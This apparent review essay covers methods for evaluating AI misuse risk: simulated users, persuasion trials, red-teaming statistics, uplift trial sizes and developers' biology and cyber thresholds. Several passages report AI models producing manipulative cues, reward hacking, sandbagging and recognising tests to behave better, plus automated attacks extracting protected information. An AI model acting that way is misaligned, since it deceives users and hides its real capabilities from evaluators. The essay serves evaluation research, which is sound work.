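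The trial took place in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details and at playing patients. The participants were also imagining an illness, so they may have taken less care than someone with real symptoms. But they and the simulated users worked from the same written scenarios, so the difference between the two groups reflects how each used that information.

### Customers who are too cooperative

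Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found a similar gap in customer service. They had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 airline and retail requests to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

People often wrote short messages, gave details only when they had to and complained when things went wrong. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. For each such habit, Zhou and colleagues calculated

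similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of about 48 out of 100. An overall index combines such measures with the agent's success rate and the users' ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

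More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Instructing one model to imitate the human habits the study identified made some of those habits more realistic but lowered the model's overall index from 70.9 to 64.6. Models trained specifically to imitate users did no better. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions rather than to realism.

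*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the same benchmark's retail tasks. Simulated users made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

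A more favourable study, *SimulatorArena* (2025), tested simulators that had profiles of different users and concluded that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people when evaluating AI assistants. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because a simulator could rank assistants roughly as people do and still give the wrong success rate for each.

### Simulated targets of persuasion

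Ranking is not enough for a persuasion test meant to measure how many people change their minds. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models on posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions and publicly mark the replies that persuade them. They used 3,016 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Each model played the poster and judged every reply separately.

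The models were wrong 41.1% to 46.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other people might not do much better, since it is hard to predict how one stranger will react. But the models also misjudged how often people change their minds. The test was built so that half of the replies had worked, but the published error rates imply that GLM-4.7 accepted about 33% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%. The same set of arguments could therefore look weak or very persuasive depending on which model played the target.

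The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. Getting the same result from several simulated targets is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the targets may all make the same error. Chen and colleagues avoided one form of circularity by labelling the arguments with GPT-5.1, which was not among the eight models, although two other OpenAI models were.

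Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to rate their belief after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their ratings, while the rest changed theirs substantially early on and then partly reversed the change. The researchers then built a simulated target that records its beliefs as probabilities and updates them after each argument. A grading model scored its conversations 81.3 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people's conversations and 64.7 for those of an ordinary model playing the target.

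Tracking beliefs explicitly looks promising, but GPT-5.4 did the grading and GPT-5.4 mini wrote the simulated target's replies, so the grader may have favoured a related model. A deliberately naive persuader moved the ordinary simulated target towards its side (+0.076) but moved the belief-tracking one away from it (−0.069). Moore and colleagues found that the choice of target also changed which leading models ranked as most persuasive.

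Using simulated people can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues supplemented their human experiments on manipulation with simulated conversations about public policy. When Gemini was told to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies to simulated people and 30.3% of its replies to real people contained a manipulative cue. Without those instructions, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%.

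Akbulut and colleagues think the increase probably arose because real and simulated participants behave differently. Each persona had preset levels of expertise and resistance, and one that challenges every suggestion may provoke more pressure than a typical participant would. The simulations also allowed instructions more adversarial than would have been ethical with people, which could explain some of the gap if the researchers used them. The automated judge adds further uncertainty, because it was right on 94.8% of clear examples but only 57.3% of a set chosen to include difficult ones.

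### When automation finds more than people do

Automated attacks can succeed more often than manual ones. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges, such as getting a model to reveal protected information. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

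The two groups were not comparable, because users chose their own approach. Those who wrote programs may have been more skilled or determined, and a program can make far more attempts. How the sessions were classified may also have added to the difference. The researchers initially labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. People who gave up quickly would therefore usually count as manual failures, though those who succeeded quickly would likewise count as manual successes.

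The "automated" group also included people who combined programs with manual work. These mixed cases made up 187 of the group's 347 and succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the 160 purely automated cases. People may have combined methods mainly on challenges where one method had already failed, so the lower rate doesn't show that adding a person makes a program less effective. On some challenges, successful manual users were about five times faster.

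In 2024, Li and colleagues found the opposite, with human testers far outperforming the published results of automated attacks. Neither comparison randomly assigned testers to a method, so neither establishes whether people or programs are better in general. Together, the results are a good reason to use both people and programs, since a safeguard that withstands one may fail against the other.

### Finding failures, comparing versions and estimating effects

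Automated testers are best suited to finding failures, because someone can read the transcript and check that the failure is real. Anthropic uses Petri this way in simulated workplaces and other settings, then reviews the transcripts manually and treats its estimates of failure rates as rough. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence of safety, because the tester may have missed a failure or the model may have recognised the test and behaved better.

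Petri's conversations are still fairly easy to tell from real ones. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how often they passed as real when compared with conversations from actual use. In tests for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, the rate was 4.6%. Giving the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code raised the rate to 32.8% but did not significantly change how often the model cheated, so the lack of realism may not have mattered much for that behaviour. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that more lifelike individual messages did not help, because the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations still made the tests recognisable.

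Simulation is also useful for comparing two versions of a model, provided that the simulator, the grader and the settings stay the same. If the true rates are h₁ and h₂ and the simulation adds errors b₁ and b₂, the measured difference is

(h₂ − h₁) + (b₂ − b₁)

When two simulated results are compared, their errors cancel only if they are equal. In Akbulut and colleagues' figures for one model, the simulation overstated the rate of manipulative cues by 34.2 percentage points with instructions to manipulate and by 13.5 points without them. It correctly showed which condition produced more cues, but it put the difference at 42.2 points instead of 21.5. The errors will probably be more alike for similar versions of one model than for models from different developers, so a simulated ranking of unrelated models is less reliable.

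Estimates of uplift or persuasion need to be validated with people because they are meant to measure effects on what people do. The medical trial shows that a simulated user can get even the direction of uplift wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) similarly ran a persuasion task first on a rule-following program and then on people assigned the same preferences. For uplift, the test with people would also need a control group.

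## Designing a test that accounts for the gap

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to run cheap tests first and save the trials for questions that nothing else can settle. A workable order is:

1. Name the actor, the person or group whose misuse the evaluators are worried about, and list the resources they have.
2. Choose the outcome and decide how large a change in it would matter.
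3. Test the model alone on one-message tasks with its safeguards off. Stop if it clearly lacks the ability.
4. Have adaptive testers try to get past the safeguards of the version that people will use.
5. If the whole task takes place on a computer, let an agent attempt it.
6. Run a trial with people if the answer still depends on what they do with the model's help.

### The actor

Developers differ widely in how they describe the people who might misuse their models. Of the twelve safety policies Zhang surveyed, Magic's describes someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Cohere's and Nvidia's don't describe an actor. Without a description, nobody can say whether five attempts or a hundred would be a realistic number for a test to allow.

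Zhang proposes describing every actor by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Writes prompts in existing products | Invents new methods |
| Knowledge of the field | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 or more |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large dedicated facilities |
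| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

The profile then guides the design of the test. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and can spend several months but very little money. This person knows the facts that a multiple-choice test covers, so evaluators would learn more from planning tasks and from participants with similar training. Another example is a group of five criminals with more money, about a week and little knowledge of their target. Knowledge questions and a series of linked sessions are more relevant for this group.

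The tiers can be hard to apply. Zhang puts the researcher in the second tier for technical skill, which covers people who can run their own copy of a model, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer products, which fits the first tier. The choice of tier helps determine which models and methods the test should include, so two people could assign the tiers independently and report how often they agree.

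The taxonomy allows 12,500 different profiles and does not rank them by likelihood or potential harm, so evaluators still have to decide which actors to test. The funding tiers are based partly on forty terrorist plots in Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000, but AI could change what a given sum can buy. A written profile is useful mainly because evaluators commit to it before they see the results.

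### The outcome

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety research should focus on uplift in harmful tasks, which they call harmful capability uplift. Their main measure is a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

If nobody succeeds without the model, U becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that deserves the highest level of scrutiny.

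The ratio of scores with models to scores without them is easy to understand, but it is less comparable across tasks than Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, because its maximum depends on the control group's score. In the written biology trial, people without models scored 58.2% on Long-Form Virology, so even perfect scores with models would have given a ratio of only 1.7. Vaccaro and colleagues give 5 as an example of a level of concern, which that task could not have reached.

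Small trials can also produce an infinite ratio by chance. If 6.6% of people can do a task unaided, a control group of ten would have no successes about half the time, and a single success in the model group would then trigger the warning. Evaluators should therefore also report the difference in success rates, and decide beforehand how many extra successes per hundred people would matter.

The task has to be a harmless substitute, or proxy, because nobody can ethically ask participants to make a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating the proxy and the real task on 18 features, such as complexity and the materials required, and calculating how similar the two are. They would extend a proxy's results to the dangerous task only after the proxy had predicted results on similar safe tasks.

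This is a sensible idea, but the details need work. The paper's main text requires a proxy to explain more than 25% of the variation in results, while the appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. With the illustrative values in the worked example, a proxy with no similarity to the real task would have a 68% chance of counting as valid. The final inference, from safe tasks to the dangerous one, also remains an assumption. Listing the parts of the real task that the proxy leaves out, such as buying materials, at least lets readers judge that assumption.

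### Screening with cheap tests

A screening test is useful if models that have the ability rarely score low on it. Suppose that evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model could give serious help with a task. Their test catches 95% of models that could and wrongly flags 20% of models that could not. If the new model scores low, the chance that it has the ability falls to

(0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 1.5%

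If refusals or poor prompts cause the test to catch only half of the capable models, a model with a low score still has a 13.5% chance of being capable. A low score therefore rules out an ability only if refusals did not hide it and elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, was strong. Strong elicitation means giving the model suitable tools, good prompts, many attempts and a large token budget. Evaluators should also include any further training that the actor could carry out.

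Models may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can check for this by giving the model harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If it does well on those and badly on the dangerous ones, refusals or sandbagging may be hiding what it can do, or it may know less about the dangerous subject.

Even a reliable low score applies only to the model working alone. The graduate researcher might spot and correct a mistake that a novice would miss, and so succeed with a model that fails by itself. Zhang suggests giving the model hints that represent what the actor already knows, so that the test measures how much the model helps with the rest of the task.

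A high score is less conclusive. In the example, it raises the estimated chance that the model could give serious help from 20% to only 54%. It also doesn't mean that a person using the model would succeed, as the laboratory trial showed. A high score is a reason to run further tests.

A low score also justifies further tests if the success rate is still rising with the number of attempts, or if most wrong answers are near misses, because feedback from a user might be enough to make the model useful. An agent test is especially worthwhile when the model can check its own work.

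### Testing safeguards separately

Evaluators need to test a model's ability with its safeguards off, and test the safeguards separately in the version that people will use. In the formula A × (q − p₀), safeguards determine A, the chance of getting a harmful reply, and the model's ability affects q − p₀, the difference that a reply makes. A single test with safeguards on measures only the product, so a low result could mean either that strong safeguards are restraining a dangerous model or that its replies would help little even without them.

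Those two situations call for different decisions. A model with dangerous capabilities is safe only while its safeguards hold, and Zhang points out that users can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, which its developer cannot recall once it is released. For an open-weight release, evaluators should assume that A could be close to 1.

Multiplying the two results assumes that replies obtained despite the safeguards are as useful as those from the unprotected model. If testers get past the safeguards 30% of the time and the unprotected model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, the formula predicts an uplift of 6 points. If a small trial with safeguards on finds only 2 points, the replies people get may be too vague or inaccurate to help much. The trial would need enough people to distinguish 2 points from 6.

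### Separating the person, the model and the conversation

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Comparing them shows whether the model helps people and whether people add anything to the model. Running each condition both with one message and with free interaction also shows what a one-message test would have missed. The success rates in this table are invented.

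| | One message | Free interaction |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 10% | 15% |
| People with the model | 25% | 40% |
| Model alone | 45% | 60% |

In the one-message column, people alone get one page of reference material, people with the model write one message to it, and the model alone answers one prompt. In the other column, people alone can search the internet, people with the model can also converse with it, and the model alone can use tools and revise its work.

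All six groups need the same tasks and the same amount of time per person. The number of replies must also match. If conversations average ten turns, people in the one-message group should receive ten separate replies to their unchanged message. Otherwise the comparison would mix the value of follow-up questions with the value of more attempts.

In this example, the uplift in realistic use is 40 − 15 = 25 percentage points. The uplift in the one-message column is only 25 − 10 = 15 points, so a one-message trial would have missed 10 points of that uplift. Comparing the model's one-message score with the score of people who can search the internet gives 45 − 15 = 30 points, which is too high because it ignores that users working with the model score lower than the model alone, by 20 points under free interaction.

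The full design is expensive. The 10 points that interaction adds to the uplift are a difference between two differences, so measuring them as precisely as the uplift itself takes roughly four times as many people in total. Evaluators with a limited budget can run both model-alone conditions, which need no participants, and recruit people only for free interaction. They would then measure realistic uplift but could not tell how much of it came from the conversation.

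The people-alone condition deserves as much care as the others, because a control group with little time or motivation can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Wei, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that comparisons between people and AI are meaningful only if the human baselines are more rigorous and transparent, and they provide a checklist for reporting those baselines.

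### How many people a trial needs

In the laboratory trial, 6.6% of the control group completed the core sequence. Suppose that a new trial should be able to detect a doubling to 13.2%. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where z₁ depends on how strong the evidence must be and z₂ on the power. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. The formula then gives

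n = 7.85 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436 ≈ 320

The trial would need about 640 people, more than four times as many as the original. At about $12,400 per participant, as in the original, it would cost around $8 million.

Researchers disagree about how strict the test should be. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they recommend 95% power at the 5% significance level and lenient corrections when a study tests several outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a 0.5% level for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field.

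| Significance level | Power | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | about 320 |
| 5% | 95% | about 530 |
| 0.5% | 80% | about 540 |
| 0.5% | 95% | about 800 |

The two recommendations reflect opposite worries but require nearly the same number of people. The choice between them matters more when interpreting a finished study. Among regular attenders in the laboratory trial, the model group did better at cell culture (P = 0.025). This result counts as a warning at the 5% level but is only suggestive at the 0.5% level. The 5% level suits a decision to run more tests, and the 0.5% level suits a general claim that models help novices. Reporting the exact P value and the interval lets readers apply either standard.

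A trial can be much smaller if it only needs to detect a very large effect. Detecting a fivefold rise from 6.6% to 33% with 95% power at the 5% significance level takes just over 50 people per group. But detecting a fivefold rise from 1% to 5% takes about 470 per group, so planning a trial requires the baseline rate as well as the ratio.

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects beyond a limit set in advance. Showing that a small effect is within the limit can require more people than detecting a large effect. With a limit of a 6.6-point rise and a one-sided test at the 5% level, about 175 people per group give an 80% chance of ruling out a larger rise if the model truly makes no difference. If the true rise is 3.3 points, the same chance requires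 about 860 people per group.

These calculations also assume that no one in the control group uses a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that four of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI, though excluding them did not change any conclusion. If one in ten control participants got the full benefit of a model, the basic trial would need about 400 people per group instead of 320.

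### Partial-progress scores

Counting how far people get can greatly reduce the number needed, because every participant provides information, including those who do not finish. Suppose that, across both groups, 40% of people make little progress, 30% reach a first step, 20% reach a second and 10% finish. Suppose also that the model multiplies the odds of getting at least as far as any given step by 2.15, the odds ratio that corresponds to a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. A standard formula for ordered scores is

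n = 6(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ [(ln OR)² × (1 − Σp³)]

where OR is the odds ratio and Σp³ is the sum of the cubed shares, here 0.4³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³ + 0.1³ = 0.1. The result is about 90 people per group at the 5% level with 80% power.

The saving depends on the model helping equally at every step. If it helps people start but not finish, as may have happened with cloning in the laboratory trial, a new trial could produce a significant result even if participants complete no more work.

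Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing the steps before the trial and counting only those that bring someone materially closer to causing harm. They should still report completion separately, with its uncertainty interval. Graders also make more judgements when they score each step, so they have more chances to make mistakes.

### The argument for description

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects this emphasis on sample size. After piloting a laboratory protocol with volunteers, the researchers concluded that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests do not make sense for uplift studies. They recommend describing in detail how the AI changes people's behaviour, because regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

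Many developers have tied release decisions to capability thresholds, so they need to know whether a model crosses one. Detailed observation of a few people using a model cannot show how they would have done without it. Such observation is still valuable, as SecureBio and RAND's review of the laboratory notebooks showed. It is most useful in a pilot, where it can reveal confusing instructions or a task that is far too hard, and alongside a larger trial, where it can explain the result.

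### Keeping up with new models

A trial can take more than a year to plan, run and analyse, while developers release new models every few weeks, and models can change during the trial. Paskov and colleagues sorted nine problems with uplift studies by how specific they are to language models, and rated only this problem as having little or no precedent in other randomised trials. Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Giving them the new models was realistic, but it made the result harder to attribute to particular models.

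Freezing the model versions avoids this problem, but the models may be out of date by the time testing ends. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the screening tests on each new model and run human trials less often.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using the results of past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score and each β is a weight estimated from earlier trials. Developers would run a new trial as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit.

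There is too little data to make such predictions reliably. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using models for harmful tasks, and only five yield a ratio. The ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5 and come from different tasks with different marking schemes. Even on one kind of task, drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 2.1 in its own system card and 1.5 in a later one. Neither card gives a sample size, so readers cannot tell whether the difference could be due to chance.

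For now, such forecasts could help evaluators decide which models to test first. They are not a good reason to skip a trial, because benchmark scores can improve without a matching gain for users.

### Harms that build up over time

Some harms don't involve completing a task. For example, a person might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot over several months, even if every reply would pass a safety test. The broader case for interactive evaluation is based on harms like this. One-message tests can't detect gradual change, and they measure what a reply contains instead of how it affects the reader. They also tend to treat all users alike, although a model may affect a lonely teenager very differently from an engineer debugging code.

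Evaluators can study these effects through records of real conversations, controlled experiments or simulated users. Conversation records show natural behaviour, but they are often private and cannot by themselves establish that the model caused a change. A controlled experiment can establish this, but it may have to last for months and expose people to the suspected harm. Informed consent, regular checks on participants and clear rules for stopping reduce that risk but do not eliminate it. Simulated users put no participants at risk, but they may not react as real people would.

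Human experiments can also make later tests cheaper. If an experiment shows that a particular model behaviour harms people, evaluators can count that behaviour automatically in new models. The experiment has to come first because more manipulative cues do not always mean more influence, as the Google DeepMind study found. Evaluators would need to repeat the experiment occasionally, in case newer models cause the same harm in a different way.

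Not every harm requires interactive evaluation. If a single reply can do the damage, such as by revealing a password, a one-message test that allows a realistic number of attempts may be enough. A person can also spread harmful work over several conversations, so it may be better to evaluate all of a user's conversations together.

### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Only the Gemini report gave confidence intervals for the score, and only the other two gave a human baseline. None fully described its elicitation or stated what result would have disproved its conclusion about the model's capabilities.

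A report on a dangerous capability evaluation should include at least:

- the success rate at several budgets, with the number of attempts, turns, tokens and hours at each
- the grader's rates of false positives and false negatives, measured on replies from the same test
- the relevant skill and training of testers or participants, and how long they worked
- the exact model version, its tools, and whether its safeguards were on
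- refusals, counted separately from wrong answers
- an interval for every rate, which allows for the fact that several attempts by one person are not independent

A score of zero needs a confidence interval too. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, or 3% for 100 attempts.

STREAM does not cover randomised trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tries to fill this gap with 33 guidelines, and recommends that each result state the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the effect with its interval, and the length of the study. For the laboratory trial, this would read roughly as follows: among novices in the Boston area, access to mid-2025 models changed the completion rate for three laboratory tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to +6.9), compared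 with internet access alone, over eight weeks. Applying the result to experts or to 2026 models would require more evidence. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better studies.

They also favour sharing data and materials so that others can check the work, but sharing is difficult when the materials describe dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes run secure registries, where evaluators would file their plans and independent reviewers would examine the methods before any data were collected. Reviewers could then confirm that evaluators had followed the plan, without releasing the tasks to the public.

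## How developers and governments use the results

People who apply a safety framework's capability threshold have to judge from the evidence whether a model has crossed it, and the threshold's wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It meets the second, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. OpenAI's threshold for serious biological help concerns novices, while Google's concerns people with low to medium resources. Gupta and colleagues, a team mainly from Amazon, compared several such frameworks and found that only Amazon's explicitly required the help to be reliable.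 A model with the same trial results could therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's.

### From a biology score to a safeguard

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how a score leads to a decision. The two are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for the general public. Where refusals would have lowered test scores, Anthropic took several results from an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse.

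The model scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), against an expert average of 0.221. On two long virology tasks for agents, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Results were mixed on another test, of evading DNA suppliers' screening, where the model met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work.

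Anthropic concluded from these results that the model may have crossed CB-1, and it treats the model as if it had. Its safeguards include filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's files. A high score leads to these safeguards even though nobody has shown that novices could make a weapon with the model's help.

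Once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, Anthropic may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed it. That removes much of a developer's reason to pay for a large trial with novices.

The VCT score no longer distinguishes well between new Claude models. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and all four scores are more than twice the expert average.

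For CB-2, Anthropic relied more on human experts, who worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0, so the result depends heavily on who is on the panel.

Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold because it produced few original ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that took expertise to catch. The model often reassured users that obstacles didn't matter, then readily revised the plan when someone challenged it. Users who didn't know how to challenge it tended to carry its errors forward. A single-message test would have shown the first bad plan but not which users could get a better one.

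Automated tests also covered new weapons. On an RNA design task, the model's best designs beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people who had taken the same test. Its results improved when it could read eight earlier attempts by another model and their scores. But it then also had 24 hours instead of two and twice as many tokens, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

Anthropic introduced the extra safeguards before a model crossed CB-2. In June 2026, it placed Mythos 5 below that threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It still restricted access to some biology research, and did the same with Mythos 5.1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division for the next version, with Fable available to everyone and Mythos to organisations that apply for access.

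Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that version 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have crossed it. Without that score, even outsiders who check the results can't check Anthropic's decision.

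### What replaced the small planning trials

Anthropic's early trials were small. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 trial with 30 experts in three groups that found no significant uplift from Claude 3, and a 2025 laboratory trial with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. In another 2025 trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Each group had only eight to ten people, so one person could noticeably change the average. In a group of nine, one person who scores 50 points above the rest raises the average by more than 5 points.

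By April 2026, Anthropic was also counting the critical failures in virology protocols that people wrote with a model's help. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of that month's system card, the protocols averaged 4.3 failures with Claude Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People averaged one more failure with the newer Opus than with the older one, so differences of about that size may be noise.

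The September system card describes a different kind of exercise, in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant-disease specialists. They scored slightly higher than the others, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

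All five teams had the model, so the exercise measures how far a model closes the gap between generalists and specialists, but not uplift. Anthropic had only opinions as evidence of uplift. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. In the November exercises that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce unaided, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

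Such opinions are a poor substitute for a control group. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the control group grew more confident in models, but the results did not match that confidence.

### OpenAI's ratings and an outside check

OpenAI rates models as High or Critical in each category of danger. A High rating requires adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

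GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI classified as Critical for cybersecurity. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, then built working attacks. One working attack proves that the model has the ability, however many other attempts fail, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks support this conclusion. Proving a biological capability takes longer because a plan that looks right may still fail in the laboratory.

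OpenAI is also trying biology tests that a model cannot pass by recalling published work. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of one such test, Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If each result gave one right-or-wrong prediction, the score of a model that was right half the time would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

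OpenAI and Anthropic now test their safeguards with conversations as well as single messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for fixed and multi-turn attempts to get past safeguards. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave bad responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns.

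A simple benchmark of fixed requests led directly to a change in GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of versions with different safeguards switched on. An early version without the external biology filters rarely refused requests about evading DNA screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those would have missed the weakness in the model without its filters. The benchmark can't show that the new refusals would withstand an adaptive tester.

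SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October, and OpenAI released it 22 days later, on 17 November. Active Site's laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks.

The table compares the main results from the three developers. The Gemini study is the oldest, but it is the only one that measured a model's effect on a large sample of people.

| Model | Subject | Kind of test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
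| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Biology | Fixed questions (VCT) | – | 0.58, experts 0.221 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Biology | Agent tasks in virology | 2 tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Biology | Planning exercise with people | 5 teams | Generalists came close to specialists |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Biology | Planning exercises with people | 16 people in each of 2 scenarios | Feasibility at most 3 out of 10 |
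| GPT-6.2 Astra | Biology | SecureBio's benchmarks | – | Mixed changes, no clear jump |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Cyber | Agent tests | 4 main tests | Equal to or better than Mythos 5 overall |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber | Expert-led testing | – | New flaws and working attacks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Influence campaigns | Agent with simulated targets | – | Inconclusive |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Manipulation | Experiments with people | 10,101 people | Effects varied by subject |

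### Persuasion inside and outside the frameworks

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revised framework tracks only dangers that meet certain criteria, including that the harm is measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still has only three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

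In contrast, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It was concerned that people could misuse a highly manipulative model to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The definition refers to change over the course of interactions with the model, so a test of one persuasive message would not match it.

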